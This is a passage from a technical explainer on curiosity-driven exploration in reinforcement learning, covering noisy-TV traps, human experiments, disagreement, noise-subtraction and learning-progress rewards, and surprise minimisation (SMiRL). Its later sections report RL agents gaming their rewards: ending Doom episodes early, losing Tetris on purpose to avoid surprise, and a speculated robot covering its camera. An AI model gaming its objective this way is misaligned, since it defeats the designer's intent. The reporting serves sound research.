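Experimenters who add a noise source themselves know exactly what is random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. They changed the "done" action, which otherwise did nothing, so that it filled about half of the next observation with random values. A thorough test would also include a source that is always on, since an agent can resist one kind and not the other. It would also vary the number of different images, because RND may pass with two and fail with thousands.

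*Curiosity-Critic* tracks the share of steps that the agent spends among the fixed screens. For the agent rewarded with prediction error, this share fell to zero within a few thousand steps. For comparison, an agent moving at random in this grid spent 42.6% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed screens, slightly less than half, perhaps because every run started on the noisy side. RND with the position as input reached 52.8%.

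The world model's final error would have been a poor substitute for this measurement. Visit counts also did badly in the table above, even though they don't depend on what a cell's screen shows. The game score is no better, as in the getaway car example.

An agent that explores little in a noisy environment may simply be a weak explorer, so showing that the noise is responsible requires comparing its behavior in a copy without noise. In four-room and six-room versions of MiniGrid without noise, agents rewarded for prediction error visited more states than agents without a bonus. With noise, they visited far fewer states than before. If pressing a button triggers the noise, the clean copy should include a button that does nothing, since an extra useless action can slow exploration by itself.

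Passing this test is evidence only about the kinds of noise the designer thought to plant. The two-room trap, by contrast, came from a rule the researchers had added for an unrelated reason.

### Are people drawn to randomness?

It is tempting to treat the noisy television as a defect that people don't share. The experiments give a less flattering picture.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built a version of the problem for people. Participants saw a picture with three buttons under it, and each button led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, two were traps that delayed participants, and fifty made up a random region. One button under the fourth picture on the path led to a random picture from the fifty. From there, one button always led back to the path, and the other two led to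 more random pictures.

The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but they had practically no chance of reaching any except the one at the end of the path. That goal was worth 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others. After exclusions, the analysis covered 57 people.

People whose goal was worth 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, and they spent the most time in the random region. Their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, although an ideal learner would have lost interest. Some people with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, although they had nothing better to find. Poor memory doesn't obviously explain this, since 30 of the 57 people could draw the whole path afterwards. The researchers excluded four people for taking more than three times their group's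 average number of actions, so the results may understate how long people can get stuck.

A model that seeks novelty, meaning rarely seen pictures, matched people's choices better than models that seek surprise or information. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, which had no random region. The participants therefore resemble RND with a many-channel television more than an agent rewarded for prediction error. The region had fifty pictures, so each one stayed rare for a long time. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to switching channels or scrolling through social media, and caution that it differs from passively watching grey static.

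*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested randomness without that supply of new pictures. In an online experiment, 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and learned at once whether they were right. The monsters belonged to four families. Three families' preferences followed rules that differed in difficulty, and the fourth family's were random. After 15 compulsory guesses per family, people chose which family to play with in each of 250 rounds.

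| Instruction | Share of rounds spent on the random family |
|---|---|
| Learn as much as possible about all four families, with a test at the end | 36.9% |
| Choose whatever you like | 23.4% |

Choosing evenly would give 25%, so people left to themselves were not drawn to the random family. They spent the most time on the easiest one. The instruction to learn understandably changed that. Participants had a test ahead and had not been told that one family was unlearnable, so the family they kept getting wrong was the obvious one to practise.

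Ten and colleagues also modelled each person's choices. For most people, the best model used both their success rate and their recent improvement. Among people who preferred difficult families, those guided mainly by improvement spent less time on the random family than those guided mainly by errors. More of them also mastered all three learnable families (64% against 35%). The researchers grouped people by the choices they made, so the difference does not prove that attention to improvement caused the better results.

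Studies of children support the same conclusion, but less directly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. They preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more learning progress. The hiding places followed noisy but learnable patterns, so none were purely random. Altmann et al. (2024) cite earlier work in which infants lost interest in sequences they could not learn, as well as in sequences that were too predictable.

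## Replacing raw error with a signal that discounts noise

An agent rewarded for squared error earns 0.25 from every toss of a fair coin, however long it plays. A better reward would leave out the part of the error that more experience cannot remove. The agent never observes that part separately, so researchers estimate it using the disagreement between several models, a variance that the model predicts, the rate at which the error falls, or the level at which the error seems likely to settle.

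### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to predict the next state instead of one. Each model starts with different random parameters and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where K is the number of models, fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction.

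Suppose the maze robot is about to push a door in a wing it has never entered, and its five models give "open" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The variance is 0.08. At the coin machine, after many tosses, the models might give probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for heads, with a variance of 0.0002. The models still can't predict each toss, but their predictions agree because they have all learned the same average. If each model predicts the average of its own sample of n tosses, the expected variance is about 0.25/n. It falls to 0.0025 after 100 tosses, while the squared error stays at about 0.25.

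The variance has to be calculated from the models' predictions, not their errors. If two models predict 0.2 and 0.8 and the outcome is 0.5, both have a squared error of 0.09, so the variance of their errors is zero even though their predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues tried the variance of the errors as a reward in Atari games, and it performed much worse than the variance of the predictions.

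Disagreement did about as well as prediction error, or slightly better, in most Atari games with little randomness. It outperformed prediction error when the games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. In a copy of the nine-room maze, the two rewards performed similarly without a television, but disagreement did better when the agent could switch a television to random images.

The agent can also compute disagreement before acting, an advantage unrelated to noise. Prediction error requires the outcome, but the formula above uses only the current state and the action. The policy can therefore learn directly from the slope of the reward, which indicates how to change an action to increase disagreement. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm to push and grasp objects on a table. On objects it had not seen in training, the arm made contact in about 67% of attempts,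 compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy also used a slower training method, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same property to plan. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has a world model that simulates sequences of latent states. Five small networks predict 1,024 features of the next image from each simulated state and action, and the policy learns from the simulated sequences with the networks' disagreement as its reward. The agent can then head for places it predicts will be new, whereas an agent rewarded only after reaching a new place learns to return to places that were new when it found them.

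Plan2Explore was tested on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. The agent first explored without any task reward, then learned each task inside its world model without further practice. It generally beat earlier exploration methods and came close to an agent that had received task reward throughout. When an agent was trained only to make a simulated cheetah run forward, its world model was little use for running backward or flipping, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these tasks.

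Sekar and colleagues also explain why disagreement should ignore noise. The expected *information gain* from an action is the entropy of the models' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose the models are predicting a coin flip. If every model gives heads a probability of 0.5, both entropies are 0.693 and the gain is zero. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the combined prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the gain is 0.368. Plan2Explore approximates this quantity with the variance of the models' average predictions, so it gives no reward for learning how much an outcome varies around its average.

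How much computation an ensemble adds depends on the size of its models. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an ensemble of 26.47 million parameters with a single dynamics model of 2.65 million. Plan2Explore uses small networks that work on latent states, and Sekar and colleagues report that they add little computation.

Disagreement can still fail when the noise is varied enough. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found that an ensemble coped with random values in MiniGrid's grid worlds but got stuck, as RND had, in the versions of Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders with the random-photograph action. In Mario, frames of random pixels trapped the ensemble more badly than photographs did.

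Two things probably contribute. A screen of 200 random pixels has 200 times the variance of one coin, so the expected disagreement is about 50/n and is still 0.5 after 100 visits. The models also predict from the current image. When that image is itself random noise, none of them has trained on it, so their predictions of the next image need not agree.

### Subtracting predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs for each pixel or feature. One output is the usual prediction and the other, σ̂², is the variance that the network expects around it. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of this variance, averaged over the image:

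r = (error)² − ησ̂².

For the coin, a trained network predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With η = 1, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on every toss.

Nobody tells the network the true variance. It learns σ̂² by minimising

(error)²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) ln σ̂².

A large variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, so predicting a large variance for everything does not minimize the loss. The constant λ controls this trade-off. The loss is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1, the predicted variance for the coin is 0.25, which is correct. With λ = 10, it is 0.025, which leaves the agent a reward of 0.225 per toss. With λ = 0.1, it is 2.5, and the reward would be negative if the designer did not clip it at zero.

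The network needs only an extra output, so the method is cheap to run, but the settings take work. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the states an agent visited in MiniGrid under different values of η and λ:

| λ | η | States visited with noise | States visited without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 107 | 115 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 44 |

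The natural value, λ = 1, gave almost no protection in MiniGrid. The researchers attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which make the network less likely to predict a high variance. Mario was less sensitive to λ, although raising it from 1 to 10 with η = 2 still cut the distance covered under noise from 715 to 451.

With suitable settings, the method explored MiniGrid almost equally well with and without noise. In Mario and Space Invaders, it beat RND, inverse-dynamics features and the ensemble when the agent could trigger random photographs. Without that action, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better. This version predicts pixels, and subtracting the noise doesn't fix the other weaknesses of pixels as a prediction target.

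Subtracting estimated noise from the prediction error also stopped the agent with inverse-dynamics features from repeatedly entering and leaving mazes in Bank Heist to reshuffle the banks. The agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points. A version that predicted pixels discovered that the police did not chase the getaway car if it robbed no banks, which let the agent explore undisturbed in very long games. This version explored well in four of its five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

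σ̂² follows the average squared error whatever its cause. If the network is slow to learn a complicated but predictable corridor, the predicted variance can rise to match the error there, and the reward disappears before the network has learned the corridor. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not cleanly separate noise from what the network has yet to learn. They add that predicted variances may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs the method is meant to find.

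### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991 was to reward the improvement in a model instead of its error. In the simplest version, the agent measures the error on a transition, trains the model on it once, and measures the error again:

r = error before training − error after training.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of probability. The reward is the log probability that the updated model assigns to the outcome minus the log probability from the old model. Noise should produce no reward, because a model cannot get better at predicting it.

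That is true of future tosses, but not of the toss the model has just trained on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads, and one training step moves the prediction to 0.51. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2401, so the agent receives a reward of about 0.01. It would have received the same reward for tails. Training always pulls the prediction towards the latest outcome, so the agent keeps receiving a small reward for as long as it watches the coin.

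Having to measure the error again is also a problem for an *in-context learner*, a model that learns from the examples in its input without changing its parameters. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* argues that such a model's ordinary prediction errors are not enough, in general, to calculate learning progress, which requires errors on transitions the model has already seen.

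Hou and colleagues avoid both measuring the same outcome twice and keeping an old copy of the model. Their method, *learning progress monitoring*, uses two networks. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The *error model* receives the same observation and action, and predicts the logarithm of the error that the dynamics model would have made before its latest update. It learns this from a short queue of recent errors, 100 of them in the maze experiment. The reward is

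r = expected log error before the update − log error now.

If the expected error is 0.5 and the current error is 0.4, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. With constant noise, both errors are the same and the reward is ln 1 = 0. If the noise makes the error vary between observations, individual rewards are positive or negative but should average zero once the error model has trained. The agent computes the current error before the dynamics model trains on the new outcome, so the coin no longer produces a reward of 0.01.

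Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on the ratio of the errors. Halving an error from 0.5 to 0.25 earns a reward of 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.002 to 0.001. The agent may therefore spend time on refinements too small to be useful.

A reward near zero may also mean either that the robot knows the corridor perfectly or that it is looking at static it will never learn from. This ambiguity doesn't harm exploration, because the robot should leave in either case, but it means that learning progress does not measure familiarity.

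Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that it is zero when the model has learned nothing. This lower bound does not guarantee that more information always brings more reward, so it is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also assumes simple Gaussian noise, so the support for the method is mostly experimental.

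### The experiments on learning progress

In the digit test from the previous section, the learning-progress reward was similar for the predictable and random transitions from the start, and it reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and rewarded the two transitions differently until then. EDT, a method that rewards observations for being far in time from others in the same episode, kept giving higher rewards to the random digits.

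The next test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states that the agent could visit. Hou and colleagues ran it without noise, with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and with an idle action that replaced the next image with a random photograph. Agents using learning progress visited the most states under both kinds of noise, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten seeds. Without noise, agents using EDT visited the most, with 1,276, compared with about 1,269 for learning progress. The latter figure is calculated from the reported average for learning progress over all three conditions, 1,347.6, which was 7.6% above that of the next best method.

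MountainCar, a task in which a car moves through a valley, tests continuous actions. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives coverage as a percentage, with the reported spread. EME is another method based on distances between states.

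| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was present, but it started from a lower level than four of the other methods. The ensemble was clearly better without noise. Learning progress's lead under noise is much less certain because there were only five seeds. If the spreads are standard deviations, that 6.0-point lead has a standard error of about 6.9, while the ensemble's 14.7-point lead without noise has a standard error of about 4.2.

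The drop from 90.9% to 12.8% with inverse-dynamics features is far too large to be chance, and it fits the earlier evidence that these features do not filter out noise the agent triggers. The poor result for noise subtraction is harder to interpret because it was already the worst method without noise and its performance depends heavily on its settings.

Hou and colleagues tested agents on three Atari games, with and without an action that displayed random photographs. In these tests, the agents also received task reward. Learning progress scored highest in four of the six combinations of game and noise condition. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in Space Invaders without noise, but its score there fell to zero with noise.

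Agents rewarded for learning progress also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas RND agents needed about 50 million in the same setup. These runs were short for this game, so they show a faster start but not a better final result. In a grid world with deadly lava, learning progress only matched the intrinsic curiosity module, though both beat the other methods.

Hou and colleagues estimate that the method needs about as much computation as noise subtraction and much less than an ensemble.

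### Estimating where the error will settle

*Curiosity-Critic* objects to the 1991 rewards for a different reason, which is that they depend only on the latest transition. A training step that improves the world model's predictions in one corridor may worsen them in another. Ideally, the reward for a step would be the resulting fall in total error over every transition the agent has met so far. Calculating this would require running the model on the agent's whole history after every step.

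Over a full training run, however, most of the terms cancel. Take a transition with an error of 5 when the agent meets it and errors of 3, 2 and 1 after the next three updates. The falls are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, the initial error minus the final one. The same holds for every transition, so without discounting the total is

Σₜ [eₜ(θₜ) − eₜ(θ_end)],

where eₜ(θₜ) is the model's error on transition t when the agent meets it, and eₜ(θ_end) is its error on the same transition at the end of training. Each step's contribution is then its current error minus its final error.

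The agent does not know the final error. *Curiosity-Critic* replaces it with the average error of a model that has finished learning, and trains a small network, the *critic*, to estimate that level. After every update of the world model, the critic trains to predict the error that remains. The reward is

r = current error − critic's estimate.

On a screen of 200 random pixels, the prediction error settles at about 7.07. Once the critic predicts that value, the average reward there is about zero. A fixed screen with an error of 3 and an estimate of 1 gives a reward of 3 − 1 = 2. Setting the estimate to zero makes the reward equal to the raw prediction error, and setting it to the error after one update makes the reward equal to Schmidhuber's measure of improvement.

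The critic's reward subtracts predicted error from actual error, while learning progress monitoring subtracts in the opposite order, so the two methods respond differently to new situations. Suppose the robot enters an unusual room where its model has an error of 0.5. The critic and the error model have each trained only on familiar corridors, and each predicts an error of 0.1. The critic's reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which attracts the robot at once. The learning-progress reward is ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61, which discourages the robot from exploring the room until the error model has learned to expect a high error there. This discouragement may be brief in practice, since Hou and colleagues saw the reward jump when their agent reached a new region of Montezuma's Revenge.

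The experiment uses the 30-by-30 grid described earlier, half of it with fixed screens and half with random ones. The table shows the world model's final error on the fixed screens after 35,000 steps, averaged over five seeds, and the share of time each agent spent among those screens late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time among fixed screens |
|---|---|---|
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |
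| Critic, as a neural network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Critic, as a table with one entry per cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| RND, with the screen as input | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | 0% |

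The critic's estimate for the random screens came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the fixed screens. The world model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, 21,700 with RND using the position as input, and 34,400 with one-update improvement. The tabular critic needed 25,300 steps, probably because it had to learn each cell's noise level separately.

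One-update improvement did worse than random movement, as the coin example would suggest. But random movement is a strong baseline in this grid because there are no walls and the agent starts next to the fixed half.

The agent with visit counts had a far worse world model than the randomly moving agent, even though it spent more of its late training among the fixed screens. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the result to time wasted on random screens, but something else must be involved, perhaps the order of the visits, since the world model trained only on the screen in front of the agent.

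The extra network is small, with 128 hidden units against 1,024 in the world model. The evidence for the method is limited to one grid world, and the comparison leaves out ensembles, noise subtraction and learning progress monitoring. The world model in this test also received the cell's position as input, never the static itself. Static input is one likely reason ensembles failed in the video games.

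The critic shares a weakness with noise subtraction. It learns from the world model's past errors, so it can't distinguish a screen on which learning has stalled from a random one. If the error on a fixed screen stays at 2, the critic's estimate moves towards 2 and the reward vanishes. *Curiosity-Critic* presents this partly as an advantage, because a small model should not waste time on what it cannot learn. That is reasonable for exploration, but the agent may ignore a screen that it could have learned with better training.

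### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Most of the evidence for these signals comes from environments where researchers deliberately added noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards on standard benchmarks, with DreamerV3 as the agent for all of them. Each agent explored without task reward, and the researchers then trained a task policy inside the resulting world model.

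Disagreement was among the best rewards on 25 simulated control tasks in which the agent received joint positions and similar readings. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, which the agent plays from images. The best agent trained without task reward in Craftax reached only 51% of the score of one trained with it, whereas many rewards matched task-trained agents on the control tasks.

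Keller and colleagues found that simple prediction-based rewards often matched or beat more elaborate ones, and they suggest that a simple reward can work when the environment is rich and the features are good. All their rewards used the world model's internal memory instead of raw images, so the world model may already have removed some of the detail that makes raw prediction error unreliable. A designer whose environment has passed a noise test should compare plain prediction error with the alternatives before adopting an ensemble or a second network.

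## Training an agent to prefer familiar states

Reversing the sign of an exploration bonus rewards an agent for staying among familiar states. A robot in a quiet maze could collect this reward by standing still. But if doors blow open, boxes fall off shelves and other robots bump into it, the robot has to act to keep its surroundings familiar, and may learn useful skills without any task reward.

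Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned this idea into a method, *surprise-minimising reinforcement learning*.

### How SMiRL rewards a state

A SMiRL agent measures familiarity within one *episode*, a single attempt at the task from its starting state to its end. After each action, it does the following:

1. It computes the log-probability of the new state under a density model fitted to the episode's earlier states. This is the reward.
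2. It adds the new state to its record and refits the density model.
3. It chooses the next action.

The record starts empty again in the next episode.

Suppose the state is a single number, the robot's tilt, and the density model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tilt of 0 earns −½ ln(2π) ≈ −0.92, and a tilt of 3 earns −0.92 − 3²/2 = −5.42. If the robot holds itself steadier and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, a tilt of 0 earns about 1.38, which is positive because the probability density there exceeds 1. A tilt of 0.3 now earns −3.12, down from −0.96 under the wider distribution. The agent therefore gains by keeping to a narrow range and loses more when it leaves that range.

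Most of the experiments use a separate normal distribution for each number in the state. Berseth and colleagues leave out the constant −0.92, so the first two rewards become 0 and −4.5. This doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, but if lengths can vary, keeping the constant would penalize every step and give the agent a reason to end an episode early.

For Tetris, the density model stores, for each square, the probability that it is full. If a square held a block in 90% of the earlier states, it contributes ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 to the reward when it is full and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 when it is empty.

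### Why the policy receives the density model

The reward for a state depends on the states that came before it. With a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of 2 earns −0.92 if the robot has been leaning at about 2, but −2.92 if it has been upright. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A value function that received only the tilt would give both situations the same estimate.

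Berseth and colleagues therefore add the density model's parameters and the number of states seen so far to the agent's state. For the tilt, these are the mean, the standard deviation and the count. The count matters because it determines how far the next state moves the model. If the mean of 9 tilts is 0, a tilt of 2 raises it to 0.2, but after 99 tilts it would raise it only to 0.02. With this information in the state, the reward and the model's next update follow fixed rules.

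The policy can then also learn how its actions will affect later rewards. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building the shelter puts the robot in unfamiliar states, but conditions inside hardly change, so the density model soon fits them well and the rewards rise.

### The link to entropy

SMiRL's goal is to lower the entropy of the states the agent visits. The agent does not know the true distribution of those states, d, but the average surprise under any density model p is at least as large as the entropy of d:

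Σₜ H(sₜ) ≤ −Σₜ E[log p(sₜ)],

where p is the density model before it includes sₜ. The right-hand side is the expected total reward with its sign reversed, so a higher reward means a lower ceiling on the entropy.

At each step, the two sides differ by the KL divergence of d from p, as they did for the chance door. This difference is zero if the density model matches the true distribution.

With a simple density model, average surprise can stay above the true entropy of the states, even after unlimited training. Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off, each half the time. The entropy of the pair is 0.69, but a model with a separate probability for each lamp gives an average surprise of 1.39. It would give the same value if the lamps switched independently, so the agent gets no extra reward for keeping them matched.

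### How the score relates to prediction error

SMiRL's density model only estimates how common each state has been in the episode. It does not predict the next state from the current state and action, so its "surprise" is closer to novelty as Barto and colleagues use the term.

The score is still related to squared error. If the standard deviation is fixed, the agent in effect minimises the squared error of a predictor that always forecasts the episode's average state.

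For images and some of the robot tasks, Berseth and colleagues also tried computing the score on features from a variational autoencoder. The reward is the log-probability of the image's features under a normal distribution fitted to the features from the current episode. Reconstruction error helps train the autoencoder but is not the reward. The autoencoder keeps learning across episodes, so the same history can produce a different reward later in training. This weakens the argument for adding the model's parameters to the state, although the researchers found that the continued learning did not hurt their results.

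In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) minimise the error of an actual forecast. Each robot has one network that chooses actions and another that predicts the next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm favours pairs of networks with the lowest average prediction error. The action network therefore improves only through the prediction network's score, and the researchers say it is hard to tell whether the behaviour adapts to the predictions or the predictions adapt to the behaviour.

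In Kaiser and Hamann's main simulation, 100 robots move on a grid and sense which nearby cells are occupied. The researchers left out a 10 by 10 grid because the robots would fill it completely. A predictor that always predicted "occupied" would then be perfect, whatever the action network did.

### Results in Tetris, Doom and robot simulations

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with RND, the intrinsic curiosity module, and an agent trained on task reward. They used 6 random seeds for Tetris and Doom and 12 for a simulated two-legged robot, the "humanoid". The Tetris board was 4 by 10 squares, and each piece was made of three squares.

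| Task | SMiRL agent | Novelty-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Near-perfect play with no deaths after 3,000 rounds of training | Built more and more varied patterns, and their scores fell |
| Doom, two levels with enemies throwing fireballs | Learned to dodge | Did worse as training went on |
| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | Braced itself at the edge | Jumped off |
| Humanoid on a pedestal, with objects thrown at it | Stayed on reliably | Jumped off |
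| Humanoid on a backward-moving treadmill | Jumped forward to stay on longer | Rolled around |

In Tetris, SMiRL matched the agent trained to avoid losing. That agent received a reward of −1 when it lost and 0 otherwise, while SMiRL gave feedback after every move.

These tasks suit a SMiRL agent because falling, dying and filling the board all produce unusual states. Novelty-seeking agents did badly for the same reason, so the comparison doesn't show that seeking familiarity is a better objective in general.

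SMiRL can work together with an exploration bonus such as RND because SMiRL rewards states that are familiar within the current episode, while RND rewards states that are novel relative to training as a whole. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room through doors whose positions changed each time. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With a count bonus added, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. An exploration bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on the treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal.

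Berseth and colleagues also added SMiRL's reward to ordinary task reward. This sped up learning considerably in the harder Doom level and in a walking task, and reduced deaths and falls. Starting the density model with eight recorded walks helped further. That variant comes close to measuring familiarity against recorded data rather than against the current episode.

The weight on familiarity has to be chosen carefully. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set hourly electricity prices in a simulated office, to persuade workers to use less power at expensive times. With a SMiRL weight of 0.12, the agent reached the best reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without SMiRL. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it ended up worse than the agent without SMiRL.

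Even the best agent created a large spike in electricity use just before the expensive period. The spike was predictable and cheap for the building, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same.

### The dark-room objection

An agent that only minimises surprise should find a place where nothing happens and stay there. This *dark-room problem* comes from a debate about the brain. According to the *free-energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things persist by minimising free energy, an upper limit on surprise. Critics object that animals play and explore instead of settling in dark corners.

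The objection applies to SMiRL. In a room where the sensor readings barely change, the standard deviation might shrink to 0.001, and the agent would receive a reward of about 6 for each reading at the mean. Without a minimum standard deviation, the reward has no upper limit.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on what an organism expects. Most animals have evolved bodies and brains suited to a varied world, so they would find a dark room surprising and leave, though animals adapted to caves do live in the dark.

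An agent that always expects light with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 at each lit moment and 2.30 at each dark one, so it has a strong reason to leave a dark room.

This answers the objection only for an agent whose expectations are fixed in advance. A SMiRL agent normally starts each episode with no expectations. A designer could start its record with 90 lit states and 10 dark ones, but the agent would keep adding to that record. If it could easily leave the dark room, it would still do better to leave immediately. But if it stayed for 900 steps, 91% of its record would be dark, and the penalty for another dark state would be only 0.09.

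Fixed expectations would last, but they work much like task reward. Adding ln 0.9 for light and ln 0.1 for darkness rewards the agent for being in the light. Berseth and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish SMiRL from methods that encode the task reward as a prior over states.

Thornton raises a related difficulty in the 2012 conversation. A theory that puts no limits on expectations can describe almost any behaviour as avoiding surprise. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, each with a different way of assigning probabilities to pixels. When a pink blob appears, one crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, one does nothing, one wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at, and one flees. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. An engineer would still have the hard task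 of choosing expectations that produce useful behaviour.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the principle differently in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that to avoid surprise over a long period, an agent should learn about its surroundings now, even if that is surprising at first. Their formula includes a reward for expected information gain, which can lead an agent to leave a dark room.

SMiRL's reward has no such term. Looking ahead helped in the maze with enemies because staying put remained surprising there. In a still, safe room, the agent has little future surprise to avoid, so a longer horizon gives it no reason to leave.

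### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues answer more practically that they intend SMiRL for unstable environments, which disrupt an agent even if it does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving, so the agent has to act to keep the board orderly. They accept that SMiRL may do nothing interesting in a stable environment, such as a maze where nothing else moves.

To measure an environment's stability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one trained with SMiRL, one trained with RND and one acting at random. The table gives the SMiRL and RND entropies relative to the random agent's, averaged over three seeds. A negative sum of these two values indicates an unstable environment.

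| Game | SMiRL | RND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The sum is a rough guide at best. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent ended with higher entropy than random play, so the sum partly reflects a failure of training. In Gravitar, SMiRL lowered the entropy substantially, but the game counts as stable because RND raised it by more than that. A designer also has to train both agents to calculate the sum, and can by then observe directly what SMiRL does.

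Unstable environments did not by themselves prevent the dark-room problem, even when they were chosen to show SMiRL at its best. In Doom, the agent learned to end episodes as soon as possible because each new one returned it to a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the character invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly piled pieces into one tower, which ended the game with most of the board still empty. The researchers changed the game so that losing cleared the board but did not end the episode or erase the agent's record of past states.

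In both games, the agent could avoid surprise by losing quickly, and the designers had to prevent this. A physical robot might find other ways to avoid surprise, such as covering its camera. Thornton notes that an agent that attends only to raw sensory data could reduce surprise by blocking out the data. The argument from unstable environments therefore holds only if the agent cannot avoid the disruption and can reduce it only by doing something useful.

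*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing whether an environment can enforce this by limiting resources, so that an agent could not keep up an otherwise stable routine forever. For a SMiRL agent, the equivalent would be a dark room with no food. An agent might still prefer a short, predictable episode unless the designer prevents it from ending the episode.

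### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

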